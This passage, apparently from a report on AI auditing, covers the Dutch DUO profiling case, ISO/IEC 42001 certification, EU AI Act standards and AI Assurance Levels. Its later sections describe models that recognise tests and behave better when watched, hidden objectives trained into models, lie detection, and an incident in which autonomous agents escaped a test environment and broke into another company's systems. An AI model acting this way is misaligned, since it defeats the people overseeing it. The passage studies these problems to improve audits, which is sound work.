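In the last stage, the auditors recommended that DUO justify the profile properly before using it again, investigate the selection by hand, stop using the same factor at two steps, and write a policy for managing algorithms. The larger consequences came from the government. Erasmus Magazine's *First students to receive compensation for discrimination by DUO* (2025) describes the first repayments under the €61 million scheme, which came to €200,000 for several dozen students. In 2026 the government added €2,000 for each of about 10,000 students whom DUO had fined or ordered to repay a grant, and €500 for each of another 12,000 who had received visits without financial consequences. According to Cursor's *Compensation for students DUO discriminated against*, the government set aside €80 million, half of it for administration, and the process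 may last until 2030. The audit deserves only part of the credit, because journalists exposed the problem and the minister apologised two months before the decisive data arrived.

### Which stages lack tools

Ojewale and colleagues studied the tools available to auditors at each stage of an audit. They interviewed auditors from 24 organisations and catalogued 390 tools, counting guides and templates as well as software. Some tools serve more than one stage.

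| Stage | What the tools are for | Number of tools |
|---|---|---|
| Standards | Choosing principles, checklists and document templates | 184 |
| Performance analysis | Measuring accuracy and fairness, or explaining results | 116 |
| Harms discovery | Finding systems and harms that need an audit | 43 |
| Data collection | Gathering evidence without the developer's help | 42 |
| Advocacy | Campaigning for change after an audit | 13 |
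| Transparency infrastructure | Giving auditors controlled access to models and data | 12 |
| Audit communication | Presenting results to a wider audience | 2 |

The interviews suggest that auditors need the most help in the areas where the table lists the fewest tools. Many struggled to get data, more because they lacked access than because they lacked tools. Those who had data spent much of their time making sense of it, and one government auditor estimated that understanding tables and columns took 90% of the work. The researchers found no tools designed to help auditors manage or clean data. A low count does not always mean there is a gap, since one good public register of audit reports might be enough, but the researchers found no such register.

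Auditors were dissatisfied even with the tools in the first row, where there are many. Several found the available frameworks too vague to apply or too focused on fairness, and one wanted guidance on everything in an audit apart from fairness. Ojewale and colleagues recruited many of their interviewees through their own contacts. Their catalogue ends in September 2023 and consists mostly of English-language tools from Western organisations. Newer tools for testing language models may have changed the numbers.

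### Whether a common procedure makes audits comparable

Supporters of standard procedures expect them to make audits comparable. The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* presents capAI as a way to provide an "independent, comparable, quantifiable, and accountable" assessment. A direct test would be to give two teams the same framework and system, then check whether they reach the same conclusion. Raji and colleagues did not run such a test for SMACTR, and Ojewale and colleagues did not measure agreement between auditors. The case for comparability so far rests on reasoning and indirect evidence.

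The DUO case is part of that evidence, because two auditors examined the same process without a common procedure. The accounting firm PwC, working for the education ministry, had to estimate migration background from statistics for whole postcode areas. Algorithm Audit later had data on the students themselves. The education minister told parliament in *Brief van de minister van Onderwijs, Cultuur en Wetenschap* (2024) that the two sets of results could not be compared directly because the methods differed, although the later figures suggested a stronger bias. A shared framework could have prescribed the same measure for both audits, but PwC would still have lacked the student data, which arrived only after its report.

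The choice of measure matters even when the data is the same. Algorithm Audit's figures for DUO are 2.0, 6.2 and 3.0, depending on the step. Two auditors who each reported only one of these figures could appear to disagree by a factor of three while accepting the same facts. SMACTR would not prevent this, since Raji and colleagues expect the testing stage to vary greatly between audits.

Criteria can also differ. The Dutch data protection authority held that DUO had broken privacy law by treating students differently without an objective justification, as DataGuidance reports. Amnesty International's *Netherlands*, a briefing on the same system, concludes that it discriminated by race and by economic and social situation, which Algorithm Audit had not set out to measure. These conclusions are compatible, but a reader could not combine them to rank DUO against another agency.

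In New York, by contrast, auditors shared a formula, but their ratios were hard to compare because they came from such different kinds of data. Comparable results seem to require the same criteria, measures and rules about data. A framework that only names the stages of an audit includes none of these, though a common report format would at least let readers see where two audits differ.

### The checklist objection

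Critics fear that auditors given a fixed list of steps will complete it and stop thinking. Raji and colleagues acknowledge that people may apply a checklist blindly and overlook the wider context or how several concerns interact. Companies can also use a completed procedure to make a bad product look respectable, which Ojewale and colleagues call "audit washing". For example, an accuracy test might show that a program for predicting criminality from faces performs as specified, without anyone asking whether it should exist.

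In 2019, after a scandal over childcare benefits, DUO checked whether its risk model discriminated directly. It correctly concluded that the model did not, because the profile contained no field for ethnicity. Algorithm Audit found no sign that anyone had asked whether the three permitted factors disadvantaged some groups indirectly, and the process continued for another four years.

Raji and colleagues reply that the problem is how people write and use checklists. They advise auditors to ask engineers to describe how they looked for ethical risks instead of asking yes/no questions, because a description is harder to fake than a tick. They also advise relating each item to a failure that has happened. They point out that aerospace engineers use checklists widely and that commercial aviation has about one accident per two million flights. But aviation also has strict regulators and crash investigators,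 so its record cannot show how much the checklists contribute. Raji and colleagues also cite the Boeing 737 MAX crashes as a warning.

Another reply comes from an interviewee at a large technology company, who agreed that a template or checklist was not the right answer but said many organisations "don't even know where to start". For those organisations, a list of basic questions is better than no audit. This defence is weaker for experienced auditors, including the public auditors who have checklists of their own.

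An audit procedure can also leave out the question of whether the system should exist. Algorithm Audit recommended ways for DUO to use risk profiles responsibly. A Dutch state commission on discrimination later cited DUO when it advised the government to stop data-driven profiling in public services altogether, according to Erasmus Magazine's *Stop DUO-style fraud detection, advises state commission*. SMACTR's scoping stage does allow auditors to raise this question, and the system in its child-abuse example may be cancelled as a result, but only if the company's managers are willing to accept that outcome.

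Open questions discourage box-ticking because they force people to think, but their answers are harder to compare than a number or a tick. Another of Ojewale and colleagues' interviewees suggested a compromise for regulators: a short legal minimum that everyone must meet, more precise technical methods that they should use, and best practices that the most capable could adopt. Auditors could then compare companies on the minimum and use their judgement on the rest, provided that the minimum includes questions like the one DUO failed to ask.

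## Technical standards, certification and accreditation

Legislators usually set broad duties in law and leave detailed test methods to standards bodies, where experts from companies, universities and public agencies negotiate technical documents. The best known are the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Their joint committee on AI had published 34 standards by February 2025 and was working on 40 more (Kilian, Jäck and Ebel, 2025, *European AI Standards*). These standards are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them.

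### Four kinds of standard

The word "standard" covers documents with quite different purposes, and a company can meet one kind while failing another.

| What the standard governs | AI example | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| An AI system | ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) | Safety of AI in road vehicles |
| An organisation's management | ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) | Policies, responsibilities and processes for developing or using AI |
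| How auditors carry out an audit | ISO/IEC 42006 (2025) | Planning, timing and reporting of audits against ISO/IEC 42001 |
| Auditors' competence | A European standard for AI auditors, still a draft in early 2025 | The knowledge and skills that auditors need |

The categories overlap a little, since ISO/IEC 42006 also contains rules about auditors' knowledge. But a company that advertises an "ISO certificate for AI" almost always means ISO/IEC 42001, which covers how the company manages AI, not the product itself.

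The best-known American document is the AI Risk Management Framework, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in January 2023. It divides risk management into four functions: *govern* (assign responsibility), *map* (identify a system's context and possible harms), *measure* (assess the risks) and *manage* (decide what to do about them). A supplement from July 2024 applies the framework to generative AI. The framework is voluntary, and NIST does not certify anyone against it. An auditor can draw criteria from it, but would first have to turn its general outcomes into tests that a company can pass or fail.

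### How a company gets an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate

ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for AI management systems, which are the policies, objectives and processes through which an organisation runs its AI work. To meet the standard, an organisation must adopt an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess risks and effects on people, audit itself and correct the faults it finds.

A company can claim to meet a standard without any outside check. If it wants a certificate, it hires a certifier, which examines its documents, interviews its staff and decides whether it meets the standard. Certifiers normally return every year for a shorter audit and repeat the full audit every three years. Some reformers want certificates to depend on continuous evidence instead.

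To give customers a reason to trust a certifier, accreditation bodies such as UKAS in Britain and ANAB in the United States check its staff and procedures and watch some of its audits. These bodies also review one another so that a certificate from one country is trusted in others. For example, Anthropic announced in January 2025 that Schellman, the audit firm that Desai runs, had certified its AI management system, and that ANAB had accredited Schellman for the work.

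ANAB assesses Schellman, and Schellman assesses Anthropic's management, but neither has to establish how a particular Claude model behaves. A certifier can issue certificates without accreditation, so a careful customer checks who accredited it and for which standard.

### What ISO/IEC 42006 requires of certifiers

ISO/IEC 17021-1 sets general rules for certifiers of management systems, including those that issue quality, environmental and security certificates. A supplement for AI, ISO/IEC 42006, was published in July 2025 (ISO/IEC, 2025). Accreditation bodies can use the supplement to decide whether a certifier is competent to audit against ISO/IEC 42001.

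To prevent conflicts of interest, the final draft of ISO/IEC (2025) bars certifiers from advising their certification clients on managing AI, information security, data protection or risk. Certifiers also may not carry out a client's internal audits, even under another name such as "inspection" or "assessment". They may teach public training courses, and they may point out opportunities for improvement during an audit as long as they do not recommend specific solutions. New York's bias auditors disagreed about this boundary between auditing and advising, and a similar rule would have settled the question.

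Under the draft, an audit team also needs knowledge of AI methods, the relevant law, and the client's industry and products. One person rarely has all of this, so the certifier may assemble a team that has it collectively. The required knowledge depends on what the client does, so a team that understands fraud detection may not be qualified to certify a company that makes image-recognition software for hospitals. The people who choose the team and those who review its report need relevant knowledge too, which should make it harder for an office with no AI expertise to approve audit reports uncritically.

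ISO/IEC 42006 includes a method for calculating how long an audit must take, based partly on the number of people who work on the client's AI. Without such a method, certifiers could compete by offering shorter audits. Certifiers must also carry insurance or an equivalent, in proportion to their clients' turnover. This covers losses from failures in the organisation's duties under ISO/IEC 42001, but not harm caused by the client's AI product.

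### What the certificate leaves out

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate contains no test results for any model. For example, a vendor's hiring tool might have an impact ratio of 0.70 for women. The vendor has assessed the risk of bias, recorded the figure, and had a manager accept it under the company's own policy. ISO/IEC 42001 sets no minimum ratio, so an auditor could reasonably conclude that the vendor followed its process. A demanding auditor might challenge the policy, but a customer who sees only the certificate can't tell whether that happened.

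The certificate may also cover only part of the company. Before relying on the certificate, a customer would need to check that its stated scope includes the product in question.

Evidence about the management system can still help certifiers judge a product. ISO (2025) explains that certifiers can combine an ISO/IEC 42001 audit with a broader scheme for certifying AI products. They would then have to examine the product against separate criteria, but could reuse the management findings to avoid checking the same things twice.

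### What older certificates achieved

ISO/IEC 42001 is too new for there to be much evidence about its effects, but researchers have studied older management-system certificates for two decades. The closest parallel is ISO 14001, the environmental management standard. It requires a factory to set environmental objectives, monitor its progress and audit itself, but does not limit how much it may pollute.

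*Covenants with Weak Swords* (Potoski and Prakash, 2005) compared over 3,000 American facilities that regulators classed as major sources of air pollution. Certified facilities reduced their emissions more than uncertified ones. Cleaner facilities might have been more willing to seek certification, so the study modelled that decision and controlled for each facility's past emissions and legal compliance. The difference remained, though statistical adjustment cannot fully replace randomly assigning certificates.

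Barla (2007), in *ISO 14001 Certification and Environmental Performance in Quebec's Pulp and Paper Industry*, used monthly data from 37 mills between 1997 and 2003. After certification, the mills' discharge of oxygen-depleting waste fell by about 9%, but suspended solids and rejected process water did not fall. The results varied widely between mills, so certification was a poor guide to how any one mill would perform.

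In *Quality Management and Job Quality*, Levine and Toffel (2010) studied ISO 9001, the standard for quality management. They compared nearly 1,000 companies in California, matching those that adopted the standard with similar companies that did not. The adopters were more likely to survive, and their sales and payrolls grew faster. ISO 9001 does not directly address workers' safety. Injury rates fell slightly, but the total cost of injuries did not.

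These studies suggest that management certificates can do some good, with modest and uneven effects on the people or places at risk. The findings may not apply to AI. Factories measure their discharges in physical units and report them to governments, whether or not they hold a certificate. No comparable public record exists of the harm AI systems cause, so a similar study of ISO/IEC 42001 would be difficult.

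### How standards work under the EU AI Act

In most countries, a company that follows a standard gains a better reputation or easier sales. The EU AI Act adds a legal advantage. *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* traces this design to European product safety law, in which legislators state the essential requirements and standards bodies work out how to meet them.

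The European Commission asks the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write standards for particular parts of the AI Act. After they publish a standard, the Commission checks whether it accurately reflects the law and, if it does, cites it in the EU's Official Journal, as the Commission's *General FAQ* explains. Authorities must then presume that a system built to the standard meets the legal requirements the standard covers, unless someone shows otherwise (the "presumption of conformity").

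A provider, the company that develops a system or has it developed, may demonstrate compliance without following the standard. But Kilian and colleagues warn that authorities may be biased against companies that rely on alternatives such as an expert legal opinion, particularly small companies that could not afford to buy and apply the standards.

For most high-risk uses, the provider checks its own system. Only some cases involve a notified body, which is an outside organisation that a member state has designated for the task.

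| High-risk system | Who assesses it | Original start date | Date since July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring, education, credit and most other listed uses | The provider | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Biometric systems | The provider, if it has fully applied harmonised standards or equivalent specifications from the Commission; otherwise a notified body | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
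| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | Whoever the law on that product requires, often a notified body | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Under Article 43 of the Act, a provider of biometric systems that has no such standards or specifications to apply must use a notified body. Late standards therefore mean more outside checks for biometric systems, but not for other listed uses.

European and American approaches to hiring tools differ in scope and in who checks compliance. New York requires an outside auditor to perform one narrow calculation. The EU will require providers to manage risks, data quality, record-keeping, human oversight and accuracy, but they can confirm their own compliance with all of these requirements. In *Conformity Assessments and Post-market Monitoring*, Mökander, Axente and colleagues (2021) described the draft Act as, in effect, a Europe-wide system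 of AI auditing. They asked legislators to turn its vague concepts into verifiable criteria and to add safeguards where companies check themselves.

Notified bodies also need the right expertise. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, provides for codes that specify which products, biometric systems and AI technologies each body may assess. To prevent a shortage, it also allows, under certain conditions, bodies that already check products such as medical devices to assess the AI in those products for 18 months from 27 July 2026.

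### Late standards and a postponed law

The Commission requested the standards in May 2023 and wanted them by April 2025. That month, Kroet (2025) reported in *EU standards bodies flag delays to work on AI Act* that the work would probably continue into 2026. A timeline from the Council of the EU gives August 2026 as the revised deadline, the month the first high-risk rules were due to apply.

In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC decided to shorten their procedure for developing standards. Their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that if a draft does well in the public consultation, they will publish it without the usual formal vote. The drafters will deal with any comments in the next version.

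The first result was EN 18286, a standard for quality management systems. The standards bodies adopted it on 12 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. It supports Article 17 of the Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to manage quality throughout a system's life. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as the first of a set that will also cover risk management, cybersecurity and logging. The standard creates a presumption of conformity only after the Commission's review and a citation in the Official Journal.

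ISO/IEC 42001 could not simply fill this role. The JRC, the Commission's research centre, objected that international standards tend to protect the objectives of the organisation that uses AI, whereas the Act is meant to protect the health, safety and rights of individuals. For example, a bank might regard a biased lending model as a modest risk to its business, even if the model seriously harms the applicants it rejects.

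By summer 2026 most of the standards were still missing, and some countries had not set up their authorities. The Digital Omnibus cited both delays as reasons for postponing the high-risk rules. It took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first of those rules would have applied.

### What companies expect compliance to cost

Kilian and colleagues interviewed 23 European organisations, with between five and about 4,000 employees, in fields from health care to defence. They included Mistral, a developer of general-purpose models, and Helsing, a defence company. Those that gave figures expected substantial costs:

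- around €100,000 a year for compliance staff, plus 10–20% of the founders' or managers' time
- more than €200,000 for certification, at one medical technology company
- €200,000 to €300,000 a year, at companies that make legal software

The first figure would be a heavy burden for a start-up with fewer than 20 employees. Buying the standards would be a much smaller burden, since a full set of about 35, at €100 to €300 each, would cost between €3,500 and €10,500. Start-ups may not have to pay even that, because the EU's Court of Justice ruled in March 2024 that harmonised standards must be freely accessible. ISO and the IEC sued the Commission that December to protect their copyright.

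Most companies in the study considered the original August 2026 deadline impractical. They estimated that a single standard typically takes 12 months to put into practice, even with outside help, though the OECD's *Making digital regulation work* gives the study's estimate as six to 12 months. Companies that already followed medical device rules were more confident because they had staff and procedures they could adapt.

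These figures are forecasts by companies with an interest in lighter rules. Kilian also runs a company that tests AI systems, and the sample is too small to represent European industry. Still, the estimates help in judging the postponement. A company that began work on EN 18286 in July 2026 would have more than 16 months before the rules apply in December 2027. It would have about 11 months for a standard published at the end of 2026, and it would have to apply several standards at once.

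### Speed against consensus

Critics can point to how long standards take to produce. Kilian and colleagues cite a median of 28.5 months from a Commission request to a finished European standard. EN 18286, the first to be finished for the Act, took about 38 months. Because of these delays, people affected by high-risk systems must wait 16 months longer for the Act's protection.

Smith's *Navigating the AI Act standards maze* attributes the disputes among drafters to a tension between meeting the deadline and getting the technical content right. Defenders of the accelerated procedure argue that it keeps the public consultation and is only temporary. According to CMS, critics reply that a smaller drafting group and fewer steps weaken the consensus that gives a standard its authority, and some drafters expected serious harm to the process. If the faster procedure leads drafters to leave objections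 for the next version, companies may have to change their systems again soon after adapting them to the first.

### Who writes the standards

*Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) called the standards bodies arguably the most important actors in the draft law. It warned that after industry lobbying, parts of the standards might differ considerably from the requirements legislators had set.

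Kilian and colleagues found some support for this concern. They report that large companies dominate the committees, and that big American technology and consulting firms often make up most of the participants. Few of their interviewees took an active part, and several called the discussions "one-sided". A complaint to the European Ombudsman raised similar questions about transparency and the mix of experts.

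The standards bodies respond that any national member or stakeholder can comment during the consultation, and that they have set up a special group to broaden participation. These measures mainly improve formal access, whereas small companies told Kilian and colleagues that they lacked the time, money and knowledge to take part. Excluding large companies would worsen the committees' shortage of technical experts, many of whom work for such firms. Funding smaller participants would address the imbalance more directly. Manheim and colleagues propose an audit standards board, which would take over some decisions but would need the same expertise.

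### Whether standards can include real limits

One manufacturer told Kilian and colleagues that it could document how it had developed its system but did not know which performance tests an authority would accept. The complaint that standards produce paperwork is essentially that a company can keep excellent records without learning whether its system is good enough.

In *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*, Bisconti and Galisai (2026) support combining general duties about process with specific thresholds for each sector. For example, every provider would have to test for bias, and a standard for hiring software would specify which measure to use and what limit to meet. Records would help an auditor verify that the provider had run the required test and acted on the result.

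*Lost in Vagueness* (2025) calls it "hardly feasible" for a single set of standards to be general enough for every industry and still fit each context. Separate standards for each sector could avoid that problem, but writing them would take more time, and the standards committees are already late.

Some of the missing limits also depend on value judgments. Engineers can specify how to calculate an impact ratio, but whether 0.8 is fair enough depends on how much unequal treatment a society will accept. The Ada Lovelace Institute concluded from its analysis of the Act and interviews with standards experts that neither the law nor the technical standards were likely to resolve such questions. If legislators leave them open, each provider will have to choose its own limit, and an auditor will have little basis for rejecting it.

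## Levels of assurance and what auditors may see

Even when an audit applies an agreed limit, readers have to decide how far to trust the result. Suppose two auditors examine the same chatbot, and both report no evidence that it could help with a serious cyberattack. One spent three weeks sending it prompts. The other spent six months, ran the chatbot with its safeguards switched off, repeated some of the company's own tests and interviewed its security staff. The six-month audit deserves more trust.

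Audits can differ in access, time, scope and resistance to deception. Auditors in other industries signal such differences by stating whether they offer "limited" or "reasonable" assurance. Brundage and colleagues propose a similar scale for frontier AI, with four AI Assurance Levels (AALs).

### The four levels

The levels of assurance depend partly on how much of a model the auditor can see. With black-box access, an auditor can only send inputs and read outputs. With white-box access, the auditor can also see the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and activations (the values it computes while processing an input). Grey-box access lies in between.

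| Level and duration | Access | Main evidence | What the auditor can conclude | What remains unverified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited: weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several versions of one system, with and without some safeguards; a few internal documents | Private tests for dangerous abilities; the company's own statements | The system showed no glaring fault under standard tests | Other systems; abilities that take skill to bring out; any concealment |
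| AAL-2, moderate: months | Grey-box access to key systems; safety documents; incident records; staff | Repeats of company tests; extensive attacks on safeguards; decision records; interviews | The company followed its policies in the areas examined | Areas outside the sample; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high: several years | White-box access to all models; training data; all relevant records and staff | Automated monitoring; accounts of computing power; review of major decisions as they happen | There was no large undisclosed training run, and earlier findings still hold | Sabotaged monitoring tools or hardware; collusion |
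| AAL-4, very high: continuous | Full access for several independent teams; short-notice inspections of sites | Checks built into hardware; logs that reveal tampering | The company is not deceiving the auditors, even about small hidden systems | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of |

The grade describes confidence in the audit's conclusion, not how safe the company is, so an auditor could establish at AAL-3 that a developer's safeguards are very poor.

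Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. A leading company might be, for example, one that produced a system within the past year that was no more than three months behind the state of the art. In January 2026 they described AAL-1 as the peak of existing practice, and conceded that some professions would not call such a brief engagement an audit. They expected AAL-2 to become feasible by mid-2026. AAL-3 and AAL-4 still needed research, and they estimated that these would become feasible in early 2027 and late 2027 respectively, at the earliest.

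The scale is based on reasoning about what different kinds of evidence can establish, not on measured error rates for audits at each level. Several of its authors work for organisations that assess AI, such as METR and Apollo Research, and would benefit from deeper access.

### One claim at all four levels

Suppose a developer claims that its safeguards block requests for help with cyberattacks. At AAL-1, an auditor might try 300 attacks that the company has never seen and find that all of them fail. If each attack had the same independent chance *p* of success, the probability of 300 failures would be (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰, which drops below 5% once *p* exceeds about 1%. The auditor can therefore be fairly confident that fewer than one in 100 such attacks succeed. That could still mean up to 10,000 successes in a million attempts, and a more skilled attacker might use methods the auditor did not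 try. The auditor also has to take the company's word that customers get the same safeguards.

At AAL-2, the auditor switches off all the safeguards to see what the model can do without them. If it cannot plan an attack even then, it poses little risk when its filters fail. The auditor also repeats some of the company's tests, checks statistically that the tested model is the one customers use, and asks staff about exceptions. These checks might reveal that the filters work well but that a sales team switched them off for one large customer. Managers could probably still hide such an exception if they wanted to.

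An AAL-3 audit covers every version of the model, including those that only employees use. Automated monitoring alerts the auditors if someone relaxes a filter, and their earlier conclusion is suspended until they have checked the change. The remaining worry is that the company might tamper with the monitoring.

AAL-4 auditors assume the company may be trying to cheat. They use hardware checks and tamper-evident logs to look for a secret copy of the model running without safeguards. They also make unannounced inspections and offer rewards to employees who report computing power missing from the accounts. Brundage and colleagues compare this to verifying an arms-control treaty and suggest that an AI agreement between the United States and China might need this level of assurance.

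One successful attack would disprove a claim that the safeguards block every harmful request, whatever the level of the audit, so the level matters most when the auditor finds nothing wrong.

### What each kind of access reveals

Stephen Casper and colleagues made the best-known case for deeper access in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024). Queries show how a model responds to the inputs an auditor tries, but they are a weak guide to how it behaves on other inputs or why it fails. An auditor with access to the model's internals can calculate, rather than guess, which changes to a prompt would weaken a refusal, and can train the model further to see whether a dangerous ability is dormant rather than absent. Casper and colleagues also wanted auditors to see code, training data, documentation and the developer's own test results, which they called "outside-the-box"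 access.

Documents can show that a company published only its most favourable test results, or that managers approved a release before a required check. Interviews can help an auditor learn whether staff follow the written policy, and who was under pressure when they wrote a report.

Access to internal deployments helps auditors avoid what Brundage and colleagues call an "abstraction error", which is judging a whole company by one part of it. A developer may run a carefully controlled public chatbot while its engineers use a stronger research model with wider permissions. It may also protect its public service well but leave its stored weights poorly secured, so that a thief could copy the model and run it without safeguards. Auditors can use records of computing power to find systems they would not have known to ask about.

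Later experiments mostly support Casper and colleagues. In one contest, teams tried to discover a hidden objective that researchers had trained into a model. A team with the weights and training data succeeded, and a team limited to queries failed. The successful team had both the weights and the data, so the result does not show how much each contributed.

In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) tested whether auditors could make up for limited access with more queries or more computing power. They simulated auditors by training small neural networks, called probes, to carry out audit tasks. They varied the number of queries, the probe's size (which represents computing power) and its access, which ranged from the model's answers alone to successively deeper layers of its internals. For each combination, they recorded the best score that any probe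 design achieved. If a probe with little access and many queries scores as well as one with deep access and few queries, queries can substitute for access in that task.

The answer depended on the task:

- **Fairness.** The probes estimated the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups, using 1,650 small models. Queries and computing power helped more than access. This makes sense, because a gap between averages is a property of the outputs, and more outputs give a better estimate.
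- **Manipulated answers.** The probes had to detect when a developer had secretly replaced the model's answer with its answer to a different input. For example, a developer might respond to a question about a female applicant with the score of a similar man. Here access was decisive, and the layers closest to the input helped most, presumably because they retain details that would not match the auditor's query.
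- **Lies by language models.** In tests on four models with 24 to 72 billion parameters, the first step into the hidden layers gave most of the benefit. When the probes met kinds of lies that were absent from their training, deeper access did not always help, but more computing power did.

A city that audits hiring tools for bias may therefore do better to demand more data than to press for access to a vendor's model weights. For claims about deception, querying a model is a poor substitute for examining its internals. The exact trade-offs between data, queries and access to internals do not carry over to real audits, because the fairness and manipulation tests used tiny models built for those tests, and other audit methods might achieve more with the same resources. A developer that fakes answers might also fake the internal data it provides, and only checks like those at AAL-4 could rule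 this out.

### Models that behave differently when tested

Volkswagen's diesel cars ran cleaner during emissions tests because engineers had programmed them to. A language model can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it, from clues such as an artificial scenario or a familiar style of question. In a mild example, Transluce found that models answered more cautiously when the user seemed to work at an AI laboratory. Apollo Research (2026), an organisation that tests models for deception, describes the more serious possibility that a model able to deceive and to recognise tests could appear harmless until its release.

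More queries do not solve this problem, because the model may recognise those as tests too. Suppose a model gives dangerous help in 2% of attacks in ordinary use but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises none of an auditor's 300 attempts as tests, the chance of seeing no failures is 0.98³⁰⁰, or about 0.2%. If it recognises 90% of them, only 30 attempts are informative, and the chance rises to 0.98³⁰, or about 55%.

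Auditors can sometimes tell that a model suspects a test from its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. But a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. Apollo Research argues that external evaluators therefore need white-box access, meaning access to the model's internals. This lets them use "steering", which means altering a model's activations while it runs. If researchers find the activations associated with recognising a test, they can suppress them and see whether the model behaves worse. Evaluators used steering in alignment tests of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model released to selected organisations in April 2026.

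Steering depends on researchers identifying the right activity, and they may suppress something else by mistake. Goyal and colleagues' results with unfamiliar lies are a reason to be cautious about any detector that learns from known examples. Auditors can rely less on such methods if they make tests resemble real traffic and compare the results with records of how the model behaves in use.

### What outside assessors saw in 2025 and 2026

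Since GPT-4, OpenAI has supported independent tests of early model versions before release, in which outside teams apply their own methods. It cites GPT-5, released in 2025, as an example. But *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) found that developers often let evaluators only query the model, sometimes with access to its chain of thought.

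In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its users or developers. Anthropic supplied an unredacted copy, so METR could comment on what the public version left out. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6, or a weaker model, automating research and development. METR concluded that Anthropic's report did not adequately support this claim.

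Anthropic gave METR a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. The reviewers tried to mark each point where they relied on non-public evidence. Their verdict shows that a review based mainly on documents can still embarrass the company that allowed it. But the verdict concerned the quality of Anthropic's argument, and a weak argument for safety does not show that the model is dangerous.

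In 2026 autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Goyal and colleagues, three researchers carried out the only outside investigation, working at OpenAI's offices for six days. They could pursue seven questions agreed in advance but could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report.

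The Decoder reports that METR, which investigated the incident, says a full inquiry would require much more, including running every model involved, reading complete transcripts and interviewing staff. Investigators would also try to trace the misbehaviour to particular training runs, which could take weeks or months. METR accepts that a narrower investigation can establish basic facts sooner. But in six days and without the main model, METR could not test whether the behaviour would recur.

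These cases do not fully match any one level of the AAL scale. METR saw internal documents that a typical AAL-1 audit would not include. The investigators at OpenAI worked inside the company but lacked the query access that even AAL-1 includes. An overall grade could hide such gaps, so a report should also list what the auditors saw and what access the company refused.

Developers also still chose whether to grant access. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a British government institute for testing, then promised "wide-ranging access" to the organisation that had reviewed the OpenAI incident. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI offered to admit "embedded evaluators", outsiders who work inside a company with an employee's access.

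The AI Evaluator Forum, a coalition that includes METR, responded with conditions. It said evaluators should see the same systems, data and tools as the company's internal assessors, have access to its board, be free to publish and be protected from retaliation. The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026) names the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell among the signatories.

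### Trade secrets and control over publication

Developers worry that embedded evaluators could take secrets to a rival. Anthropic and OpenAI therefore sought significant control over what evaluators publish, according to two unnamed people in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026), although both companies had publicly endorsed editorial independence. Another person told Reuters that information a company considers secret can also be needed to judge a model's risk. For example, a new training method might be both a commercial advantage and the cause of a dangerous behaviour.

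Brundage and colleagues suggest giving the full report to the board, and in some cases to regulators, while the public reads a redacted version. Companies already share secrets this way during mergers, when a "clean team" studies confidential files but takes no part in decisions where that knowledge would create a conflict. If a company refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw an adverse inference, as financial auditors may do, so that the refusal counts against the company. Redactions are harder to police because readers cannot tell whether a blacked-out paragraph hides a trade secret or bad news, unless an independent reviewer has read it and is allowed to comment.

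The talks Reuters describes also covered having company employees watch the evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working at two companies at once. Both measures would reduce leaks, but observers could learn the tests and discourage staff from speaking openly. Brundage and colleagues instead want tests that the company cannot observe or influence. A ban on simultaneous work would also make scarce experts less available.

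### Keeping models and tests secure

Auditors can be easier to steal from than the companies they audit. METR (2026) disclosed two incidents from that year. In March, an attacker found a researcher's poorly protected application, stole a key to public AI models, and used about $600,000 worth of credits over three weeks. In May, during a sustained attack on METR's systems, a flaw exposed some unpublished data from private models. METR found no sign that the attackers had accessed this data, and has since hired a security lead and separated its public services from its internal ones.

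Neither incident exposed a developer's most valuable secrets. But AAL-2 auditors would need to run models without safeguards, and METR had heard that the May attackers might be seeking access to frontier models. On-site review reduces this risk, because auditors can use the company's monitored computers and leave with only their conclusions. A company can also divide sensitive material among several auditors. Another option is to let an AI system summarise files too secret to share, but auditors would have to trust the summary, so this option is weakest where deception is the concern.

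A secure enclave, a sealed area of a computer that even its operator cannot read, protects both sides of an audit. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) helped test one in August 2026. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, launched the non-profit in January to promote independent audits (Fortune, 2026). In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage explains that AVERI is mainly a research institute that runs pilots and does not aim to become a large audit firm.

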